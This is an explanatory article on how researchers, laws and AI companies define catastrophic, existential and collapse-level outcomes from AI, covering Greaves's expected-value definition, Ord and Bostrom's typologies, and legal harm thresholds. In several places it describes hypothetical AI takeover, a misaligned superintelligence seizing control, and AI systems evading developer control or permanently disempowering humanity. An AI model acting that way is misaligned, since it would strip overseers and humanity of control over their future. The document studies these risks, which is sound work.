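# Catastrophic AI outcomes short of existential catastrophe: civilisational damage, collapse, extinction and loss of meaning

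## What the question is and what the terms mean

Advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on very different scales. Researchers who study the worst cases discuss disasters that kill millions but that humanity survives, the breakdown of civilisation, the loss of human control over the world, and human extinction. They reserve the term *existential catastrophe* for an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. This is much narrower than a very large disaster, and people who worry about AI disagree over whether its worst plausible outcomes have to be existential.

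A few posts on the social network X made the disagreement public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend), agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both posts and a third by Samuel Marks, who leads one of the company's oversight research teams. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years. He added that he hopes his own research will make "extinction-level bad outcomes" less likely.

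The wording changed as others repeated it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted Marks's sentence as far as "human extinction" and left out the words in brackets. The title of computer scientist Cal Newport's response refers to a threat to kill billions of people, which could describe extinction but also many disasters that would leave billions alive. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) refers to extinction in its headline, but the remarks it quotes from Paul Christiano, a veteran of AI safety research, are instead about the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and the chance that most people could die.

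Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took the phrase for his title and objected to it. What outcomes, he asked, are similarly bad to human extinction? Marks had not named any. Benthall, who builds software for modelling large systems of interacting agents, starts from a common way of breaking down risk:

R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of a hazard, E (the exposure) is the value of whatever the hazard puts in danger, and V is how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. On the most extreme reading of the warnings, the exposure is every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. Benthall thinks far more mundane losses are far more likely. He also notices that the exposure changes partway through the public argument. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that anyone curious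 about life as something other than the apex intelligence should "go ask a chicken". Benthall takes this as a warning about domination, which involves a different exposure from a warning about death. The comparison supports his reading, since chickens outnumber people several times over and are in no danger of dying out, but have no say in what happens to them.

On the narrow point Benthall is right, because the post has no list of outcomes. The philosophical literature does have one. Three years earlier Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, had written in nearly the same words that analysts of existential risk worry at least as much about outcomes "that do not involve extinction but would be similarly bad". She gave three examples:

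- A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns.
- An oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people from then on live very badly.
- Extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

In each case the size or the welfare of the future population falls massively and stays down. So "similarly bad" can be defined by how much of that size or welfare is lost. Greaves assumes for the sake of the definition that early extinction would be enormously bad, but she notes that some ethical theories deny it.

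### The basic terms

*Extinction* means that every human being dies and leaves no descendants. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sketches one way AI might cause it. People ask a superintelligence (a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over them) to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question.

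*Civilisational collapse* is the worldwide failure of government and of food, water and power systems for months or longer. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a scenario in which a rogue AI cripples humanity's infrastructure with a cyberattack. If such an attack shut down electricity grids on every continent for a year, along with water pumps, refrigeration and payments, that would be a collapse. According to a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse that people recover from is therefore a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

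*Global catastrophe* is the loosest of these terms. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) used "global catastrophic risk" for anything that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and deliberately left the threshold imprecise. They excluded a major earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, but included a pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region escapes it. By this standard global catastrophes have happened many times, and their examples include the Spanish flu pandemic, the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion and both world wars. *Severe civilisational damage* is a global catastrophe that badly harms the systems societies depend on but leaves humanity able to recover.

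*Existential catastrophe* is the most important term to define. In 2002 Bostrom called a risk existential if its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". (The risk is the chance of the event, and the catastrophe is the event itself, though writers often use one word for the other.) He reached the definition by sorting risks by scope, which is personal, local or global, and by intensity, which is endurable or terminal. A terminal outcome annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom wrote that a worldwide "Nazi-style Reich" lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. If the same regime were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe.

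In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorted existential catastrophes into three types according to the kind of future that humanity gets stuck in. Extinction leaves a world without humans. *Unrecoverable collapse* leaves a world without civilisation. In an *unrecoverable dystopia*, civilisation is intact, "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord gave examples of the last two types in an interview with Andy Fitch. In his example of collapse, a catastrophe ruins the environment so thoroughly that nobody can ever rebuild, and humans live as foragers from then on. In his example of dystopia, which he called "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime gains global power and enslaves people so completely that they may never get out.

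People may want the dystopia they live in. Another EA Forum entry explains that Ord classifies dystopias by whether none, some, or most or all of their inhabitants want them. His examples of dystopias that people want include a world that commits itself forever to a single fundamentalist religion, and one in which humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

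### Scale, permanence and the kind of loss

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: how many people are harmed, whether the harm is permanent, and what exactly people lose. The word "doom" covers all three. In AI circles, p(doom) is shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI brings catastrophe. Axios pointed out in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It also reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave his figure for things going "really, really badly", which can't usefully be compared with a figure for extinction.

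Permanence is the easiest of the three to overlook. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nolan summarised this as extinction or "similarly severe outcomes", dropping "permanent", so the phrase would also cover a terrible war that ended after five years. The distinction affects how societies can respond. They have learned to handle epidemics and industrial accidents largely by trial and error, and Bostrom argued that this method is useless against existential risks because nobody gets a second attempt. Societies can still learn this way from a disaster that humanity recovers from.

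In a catastrophe, people can lose their lives. They can also lose capacity, meaning the knowledge, tools and institutions that let a society feed itself and develop. They can lose control over what happens next, or the sense that their lives have a point. These losses often occur together, but they don't have to. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told Fortune that extinction is catastrophic and so are "less radical" events such as the destruction of democracies. A country that loses its democracy loses control, perhaps without many deaths, and may regain it.

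The answer to one of these questions can be high while the answer to another is low. Suppose someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills half of humanity. Four billion deaths would be roughly fifty times the toll of the Second World War. About four billion people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. If they keep enough knowledge and farmland to rebuild, even over several centuries, the pandemic is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. This can sound callous, as can Bostrom's remark that, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He also insisted that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. The label "existential" covers only what happens to the long-run future, so whether it applies here depends on the factual question of whether four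 billion survivors would rebuild.

Suppose instead that governments, companies and armies hand one decision after another to AI systems, until people can no longer take any of them back. Food still arrives in the shops, but what people want never again influences what the systems do with the Earth, or later with the resources beyond it. If the systems spend those resources on ends that are worth nothing to anyone, most of what the future could have held is gone, and an existential catastrophe has taken place even though nobody has died. A gentler version is much harder to classify. AI systems in permanent control might govern well, and people might live long and happy lives under them. Humanity would still have suffered *disempowerment*, the loss of meaningful influence over its own future, but it is far from clear that it would have lost most of that future's value.

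Events of this kind may not look like catastrophes to the people living through them. Ord, quoted by Michael Aird in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, compares them to parents' decision not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, yet the decision may already have fixed a catastrophic outcome. In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, posted as MichaelA (2020), Aird concludes that some existential catastrophes are not global catastrophes, since they would bring no sudden spike in deaths or economic damage. This contradicts Bostrom and Ćirković, who drew existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic ones. The disagreement is mostly about what "well-being" means. Aird is right if damage to well-being means deaths and lost output, but Bostrom and Ćirković's classification holds if it includes the good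 lives that future people will never get to have. Under either definition, the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether an event is existential.

Four positions recur in the argument over AI, and a person can hold more than one. The first is that the worst outcomes are existential and near enough to plan for, a view Coxon, Hubinger and Marks expressed in September 2026. The second is that disasters well short of extinction are much more plausible. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) sees many real risks from AI, but says he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it. The science writer Philip Ball adds, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. The third position is that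 permanent loss could come gradually. Christiano has described a failure in which there may be no single point at which everyone recognises that things have gone wrong. The fourth is that the loss of meaning is a distinct harm, in which people survive and even prosper but no longer have a sense of purpose. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls this *ikigai risk*, or i-risk, after the Japanese word for a reason to live.

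## Definitions of existential catastrophe and what each one includes

An existential catastrophe can be defined as an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. This definition leaves open who belongs to humanity, how much counts as "most", and how to classify a loss when people can't tell whether it is permanent. Published definitions differ on cases that depend on these questions, such as a collapse from which survivors have a 40% chance of recovering, or a takeover by AI systems that then treat people well. Greaves surveyed four families of definition, based on extinction, value actually lost, expected value lost and lost potential, and tested them on imaginary cases.

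### Extinction

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two faults in it. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. The word "species" is also a mistake, because nothing need have gone wrong if people slowly evolved into what biologists would class as a new species, or if another kind of being replaced humans but shared the two properties that she thinks make humans special: intelligence and sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Nor would it be a catastrophe if Earth were empty but people were thriving on other planets.

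Her corrected version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Ord also uses "humanity" broadly. The EA Forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him asking readers to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

Under the repaired definition, it would not be an existential catastrophe if AI systems killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with conscious beings who lived wonderful lives. Greaves adds that even an AI with no feelings could replace humanity without causing one, provided it went on to create large numbers of beings whose lives went well. Many people will find this hard to accept, since everyone they know would be dead. It is a good reason to reserve *extinction* for the death of every human being, and to ask separately whether a particular extinction is also an existential catastrophe.

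Even after the repairs, the definition leaves out futures in which people survive but almost everything else is lost. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals are not those its makers intended. It takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people have conserved giant pandas.

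### Value actually lost

Greaves includes such cases by defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. To make this measurable, she defines the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that value.

On this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe has happened. For example, a dictatorship equipped with advanced AI might take over the world and seem certain to last forever. If it fell after twenty years, most of the future's value would not have been lost, so the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe, although everyone living through it had good reason to think it was.

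Some trivial acts would count as well. In Greaves's example, somebody helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes who meets whom and which people are later born, and a century later the chain of effects ends in a permanent tyranny. Read strictly, the definition makes helping the stranger an existential catastrophe. The definition could exclude such acts by requiring the loss to be part of the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami. But this would also exclude extinction, because nearly all of the loss in an existential catastrophe comes later, in centuries that go badly or that nobody lives to see. Greaves does not think the road-crossing result is fatal to the definition, since it gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers. It does suggest a different approach for anyone who wants "catastrophe" to refer to foreseeable losses.

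### Expected value lost

The alternative is to look at what an event does to the *expected value of the future*, which is the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability and summed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a definition of this kind. Greaves states the condition precisely. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

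E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α(E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

The symbols mean the following (E and V have nothing to do with the letters in Benthall's risk formula):

- V gives the value of each possible future.
- p is the set of probabilities of those futures, given the evidence that the person making the judgement has.
- E[V, p] is the expected value of the future under those probabilities.
- p_C is the same set of probabilities, revised on the supposition that C happens.
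- X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is the set of probabilities revised on the supposition that X happens.
- α, the Greek letter alpha, is a number below 1 that sets how large the loss must be. Greaves suggests 0.9 but thinks 0.5 would also be reasonable.

The left-hand side is the expected value that C destroys. The right-hand side is a chosen fraction of what extinction would destroy.

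Suppose that the future is now worth 100 and that extinction would make it worth 0. A catastrophe is then existential if the expected loss exceeds 50 when α is 0.5, or 90 when α is 0.9. Now suppose civilisation collapses worldwide, with a 97% chance of full recovery and a worthless future if recovery fails. (The actual chance would depend on the survivors and what they had to work with.) The expected value falls from 100 to 97, a loss far below both thresholds, so the collapse is not existential, however many people it kills. If the chance of recovery is only 40%, the loss is 60, and the collapse is existential at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9, so people who agree on all the facts could still classify it differently because they use different values of α.

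The result also depends on how good life would be without a recovery. Suppose the survivors' descendants farm at subsistence level forever, and this future is worth 20 instead of 0. With a 40% chance of recovery, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. The loss is now 48, which is below both thresholds. So anyone who calls a collapse existential is making assumptions about the odds of recovery and the value of a world that never recovers, as well as choosing a value for α.

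Some futures are worse than extinction. If a permanent tyranny made most lives so miserable that the future was worth −50, the loss would be 150, which passes the test at any α. However, the formula fails for people who don't think extinction is bad. Someone who expects the future to hold far more suffering than happiness might value it at −100, with extinction still at 0. With α at 0.5, the right-hand side becomes −50. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −50, so every trivial event would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that such people need another benchmark. For example, those who would welcome extinction because of what humans do to animals could measure losses against the value of human lives alone.

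### The difference between a catastrophe and the news of one

The usual way to revise probabilities on the supposition that C happens is *conditioning*, which means discarding every possible future in which C does not happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. Greaves uses a case called "secret lock-in" to show a problem with this method. *Lock-in* means that a political or social arrangement becomes so stable that it is very unlikely ever to change. In the case, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. The problem is what to say about the day the public finds out.

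Suppose that a permanent dictatorship makes the future worth 0, a temporary one leaves it worth 100, and the public's evidence implies a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. The expected value before the discovery is 90. The regime is permanent in nearly all the futures where people find convincing proof that it is, so conditioning on the discovery cuts the expected value from 90 to almost 0. The discovery therefore counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, and that the discovery is only evidence of it.

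She gets this result by replacing conditioning with *counterfactual imaging*, which keeps every possible future and considers what would have followed in each if the discovery had happened. Finding a secret document does not make a regime permanent. In the 90% of cases where the regime can still fall, the document would be misleading and the regime would fall anyway. The expected value therefore stays at 90, and the discovery destroys none of it. She reads p_C in the formula this way. Decision theorists face the same choice between conditioning and imaging in Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence of a good outcome without causing it.

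A different difficulty remains with imaging, because the verdict can depend on how one describes the event. On the public's evidence, "a dictatorship takes over the world" means losing only 10 of the 100, because the regime will probably fall, while "a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove takes over the world" means losing all 100. The description also matters for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control of the world against human wishes, because people who picture different systems with different goals are supposing different events. Greaves notes that even when the event is fixed, the claim that a takeover by unaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe could be true on one reasonable reading of the evidence and false on another.

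The formula's result also depends on when the event is assessed. If a tyranny became permanent in 2010 and everyone has known it ever since, then supposing in 2023 that it happened changes no probabilities, so the formula gives a loss of zero. The natural fix is to judge the event by the evidence people had before it.

Greaves also considers using objective chances instead of anyone's evidence. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and he seems to have been describing the situation as well as his own uncertainty. In this sense, the chance that a dictatorship will last forever can be close to 1 even when nobody outside its inner circle suspects it. The takeover, rather than its discovery, then counts as the catastrophe, with no need for imaging. However, psychology, political science and other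 fields describe the world at different levels and may give different chances, and it's unclear which to use. For that reason she leans towards evidence, but she thinks others could reasonably choose chances.

### Lost potential

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe through neither actual nor expected value but through potential. Ord's definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom revised his own definition in 2013. An existential risk, he now wrote, threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life". Alternatively, it threatens the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divided the outcomes into four classes, using the idea of *technological maturity*, a level of technology that allows close to the highest economic productivity and control over nature that are feasible:

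- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it never recovers from a collapse, collapses again and again, or stops progressing.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is irredeemably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them.

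Ord sorts existential catastrophes into three types by the kind of world in which humanity gets stuck, while Bostrom sorts them by where humanity's development fails. In Bostrom's scheme, an AI-enabled tyranny over a technologically mature world would be a flawed realisation. Permanent stagnation would include both a society of foragers with no way back to civilisation and a peaceful, comfortable society that never advanced much beyond present technology.

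What these definitions include depends on what "potential" means. On the obvious reading, it is the value of the best future still possible, which leaves out tyrannies that might yet be overthrown. Greaves gives the example of a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a global totalitarian regime that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. If the future is worth 100 with an overthrow and 0 without one, its expected value has fallen from 100 to 1. The best possible future is still worth 100, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. No real tyranny is quite certain to last, so the reading can't be right if the concept is supposed to cover permanent tyrannies. Ord evidently doesn't intend it, since he explicitly includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery" in a passage that Aird quotes in his post for Convergence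 Analysis.

Another reading defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This reading fails because it assumes that people will act as well as they can, and permanent tyranny is frightening largely because they will not. Greaves concludes that the only satisfactory way to measure potential is to weight good and bad futures by how likely they are. This is the same as expected value, and she thinks it less confusing to call it that.

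If people overthrow the regime despite having only a 1% chance, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe if we judge by the value actually lost, but it was one if we judge by expected value. On the expected-value account, the overthrow was an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Cotton-Barratt and Ord coined for an event that raises expected value as much as an existential catastrophe lowers it. This account fits better with how people have to act, because the world had every reason to do almost anything to stop the takeover when it threatened, even if luck later reversed it.

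### Permanence

A definition based only on expected value does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves shows why one might want that requirement with a case of "short-lived astronomical suffering". A powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in the twenty-first century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They outnumber everyone who can be expected to live from 2200 onwards. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss is as great as the loss from extinction, so the event meets the definition even though humanity in 2200 still has its whole future ahead of it.

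Greaves admits that the case of the sadist is unrealistic. The disasters that worry people in practice reduce the value of the future for as long as it lasts. To focus on those, her preferred definition requires the loss of "a large fraction of the expected value of humanity" to be permanent. She means that at every later date, a large fraction of the expected value of the future from then on is missing. This is true after extinction or a lasting tyranny. It isn't true after the sadist's death, even though nobody can undo the torture. Excluding the sadist's crime doesn't imply that it is less bad, since the case stipulates that it is as bad as extinction.

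Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before anyone feels the loss. If present emissions made a future climate disaster unavoidable, for example, the existential catastrophe would be happening now, even if the worst effects were centuries away.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanence more strictly. It separates an outcome from the estimated chance of that outcome, so a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. Suppose a collapse leaves a 5% chance of full recovery and a worthless future otherwise. By Greaves's formula, it destroys 95% of the future's expected value and is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens. Sienicki and Sienicki would call it a collapse with a 95% risk of being irreversible, and would count it as existential only if the capacity to rebuild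 has been permanently lost. Failure to recover by a particular date wouldn't prove that loss is permanent. Evidence of why rebuilding will stay out of reach would support the claim, for example evidence that survivors have lost something they need and can't replace.

The expected-value test is more useful to people deciding what to prevent, because they have to act before the long-term outcome is known. The stricter test guards against treating a forecast as a fact. Under both tests, evidence of enormous damage is not enough to show that an AI-caused disaster would be existential. Anyone making that claim must also address the chances of recovery.

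A permanent loss is not necessarily existential. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. If the future is worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, so eliminating the existential risk this way would leave the world worse off in expectation. The 5% loss would last forever, and the total amount lost would be enormous if the future is very large, but the loss is still far below any sensible threshold α. Aird calls changes like this "non-existential trajectory changes", and warns that the name does not mean they are unimportant.

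The choice of α matters more if such intermediate futures are common. Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk was most useful when likely futures fall into two distinct groups, very good and very bad. If every plausible outcome is worth either about 100 or about 0, definitions with α at 0.5 and at 0.9 will give the same answer once the outcome is known. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of the same argument, finds it plausible that most lock-ins that steer civilisation away from the best outcomes leave less than a tenth of the value, and so are existential. MacAskill and Assadi reply in effect that different groups may divide the resources of space and use them well or badly, so the future could have any fraction of its possible value. Nobody has evidence that settles the matter. If MacAskill and Assadi are right, it is often more informative to ask how much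 value an AI-driven lock-in would destroy than whether it would be existential.

### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki start from outcomes rather than a formula. They identify three extreme outcomes to which AI could contribute: human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. A collapse is irreversible if humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, even if people survive. Disempowerment is permanent if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and prosperous.

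Survival, capacity and influence are separate matters rather than points on one scale of damage, and a world can do well on one and terribly on another. A recoverable collapse, for instance, could coincide with permanent disempowerment if AI systems ran the recovery. The endpoints can also overlap, so the chance of avoiding all three depends on how they are related. If the chance of avoiding each one is 90%, multiplying the three figures gives about 73%, but this assumes the endpoints are independent. The chance is 70% if no two ever occur together and 90% if all three always do.

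The choice of approach changes the answer for several futures that come up in arguments about AI:

| Outcome | Greaves's preferred definition | Bostrom's 2013 definition | Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills all humans, then creates vast numbers of thriving conscious beings | Not existential | Not existential | Extinction, unless the assessment counts successors |
| Survivors of a collapse live at subsistence level forever | Existential if little value remains | Permanent stagnation | Irreversible collapse |
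| A comfortable, self-governing society never reaches technological maturity | Depends on how much value is lost | Permanent stagnation | None, if people keep their capacity and influence |
| AI governs well forever, and people can never take back control | Existential only if most expected value is lost | Depends on whether the result is irredeemably flawed | Permanent disempowerment |

Permanent disempowerment, in the bottom row, is the hardest case to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki list it as an existential endpoint even when people prosper, but add that it is existential only if the loss of influence is extensive and lasting enough to curtail humanity's future. Judging this, they write, means deciding which kinds of influence matter. If self-government is a large part of what makes a future good, a future governed well by AI has lost most of its value. Someone who cares mainly about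 whether lives are happy will see a modest loss, or even a gain.

### Values in the definition

The disagreement over AI rule illustrates a more general objection. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that any definition based on lost value ties the study of existential risk to the values of a particular group. They trace the standard definitions to total utilitarianism (the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being), transhumanism (humans becoming something more than human has value) and strong longtermism (the far future should often dominate decisions today). They point out that these are minority views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

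Their best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both this and extinction in a nuclear war next year as existential catastrophes. The population estimates they cite show how someone could reach this view. One low estimate puts the number of future people at 10^16 if humanity stays on Earth, while Bostrom has suggested that a civilisation spread across the stars could run 10^58 happy simulated minds. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of happy lives in it, humanity loses all but one part in 10^42 of that value by staying on Earth when it could have spread this far. Someone who cares about virtue, freedom or equality may think it has lost nothing important.

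A definition based on expected value seems to avoid the problem, since people can fill in V with their own values. Cremer and Kemp reply that apparent neutrality tends to hide values without removing them, and that researchers may not notice which values they have assumed. They also think Ord's plan is circular. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and then reflect at length on what its potential is, but people can't tell when they are safe from losing their potential until they know what it is. Cremer and Kemp also object that nobody has said how drastic a loss must be, or how likely it must be to last. Greaves uses α to make explicit how drastic the loss must be, but leaves its value open. She thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

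Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition, one with no value words, might have advantages, partly because some scientific settings discourage talk of good and bad. Greaves is doubtful. People discuss these events because they would be so bad, and the only existing definitions that are purely descriptive are those based on extinction, which are too narrow. People with different ethics would also still disagree. Under a descriptive definition they would agree on which events are existential catastrophes but dispute how bad those are, while under an evaluative one they would agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but dispute which events qualify. Greaves doesn't find either situation clearly better for discussion.

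The descriptive approach does have an advantage for forecasting, though. A utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism can both estimate the chance that every human dies by 2100 and know they are talking about the same event, which they can't do for "the loss of most of the future's value". Cremer and Kemp note that the media have repeatedly presented Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe as an estimate for extinction. Separate figures for separate outcomes would make that mistake much harder to make. But it is difficult to define many outcomes besides extinction without value words. Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoints, for example, depend on what counts as a "viable" civilisation and "meaningful" influence.

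In practice the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes and probabilities of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Greaves suggests using the evaluative concept to pick out the scenarios that matter, such as a lock-in involving AI, which scientists can then analyse in plainer terms. On either view, a claim that some AI disaster would be existential should describe what happens and whether people could reverse it, which evidence can support or undermine. It should separately judge the value of the resulting future, on which people may differ even when they agree about everything that would happen.

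## How AI could cause large-scale damage that humanity survives

Under California law, an AI incident can count as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A huge range of possible disasters lies between that and a civilisational collapse, and humanity would survive most of them. How severe a failure becomes depends on what spreads it and whether anyone stops it in time.

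### What law and company policy call catastrophic

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to a certain amount of harm in a single incident. The amount is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than 1 billion dollars of property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

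- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committed a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a slightly different threshold of at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least 1 billion dollars of damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators later adopted California's figures. The amended act, which the firm covers in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's text, a fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so an AI-triggered stock market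 crash would not qualify just because shareholders lost billions.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can sign, uses the term "systemic risk" from the EU's AI Act. Such a risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The definition contains no numerical threshold. The code also lists features that contribute to a systemic risk, including that it can set off chain reactions and that the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse. These two features distinguish a bad accident from a collapse much better than a death toll does.

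Under the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, global catastrophic risk covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The act lists threats from emerging technologies alongside pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. It defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent collapse of civilisation that humanity survived would be a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one.

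OpenAI has two thresholds for harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. When it published this document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave the same orders of magnitude. Google DeepMind based its Frontier Safety Framework on levels of dangerous capability instead of a death toll.

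Researchers tend to use a much higher threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population across a wide area but still allows eventual recovery. The table compares these thresholds with a world population of about 8.2 billion.

| Threshold | People | Money | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | About 1 in 160 million |
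| RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | About 1 in 80 million |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage | About 1 in 160 million |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 1 in 4 million, for 2,000 people |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | None given |
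| US act of 2022 | No figure | No figure | None given |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a global catastrophe | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | About 1 in 800 |
| Grey and Segerie's catastrophic risk | About 10% of people affected | No figure | 1 in 10 |

A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and the world economy produces a billion dollars of output in under five minutes. Low thresholds suit the state laws, which are meant to make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents early. But they make the word "catastrophic" easy to misread, because a developer's published assessment of catastrophic risk under SB 53 covers accidents the size of a plane crash as well as anything worse.

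A collapse depends on how many essential services fail, over how much of the world and for how long, so even the highest figures in the table don't mark the start of one. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe, yet farming, trade and government carried on. The state laws also refer to "a single incident", whereas a collapse would probably involve many failures that trigger one another.

### How a local failure spreads

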